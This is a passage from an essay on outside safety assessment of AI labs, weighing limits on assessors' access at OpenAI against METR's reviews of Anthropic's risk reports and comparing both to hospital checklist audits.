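Critics focused on the assessors' access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work yet existed, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with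 the assessors over time.

For a study of release checklists, these restrictions matter more than limits on access to models. Timmons learned from ward staff that English nurses neglected their plans, and the Ontario surgeon explained the ticked boxes in a confidential interview. An engineer is unlikely to admit to filling in a safety form without reading it if someone from the company has to be present.

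The agreements do allow the assessors to reveal where OpenAI limited them, which is a useful protection. Transluce, which accepts no payment for the pilot, will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. A hospital inspector who found every care plan in order had no comparable way to tell the public what they had not been allowed to see.

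Outside review has already had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Such a revision would show that the company acted on the review, though not that it changed a decision. NPR also reports that METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation.

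Embedded evaluation therefore makes it less likely that a checklist will lose its substance unnoticed, and on the present terms this effect is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But the four assessments at OpenAI mainly examine models, tests and monitoring rather than the release checklist, and an evaluator could finish any of them without learning whether a failed checklist item had ever stopped a launch.
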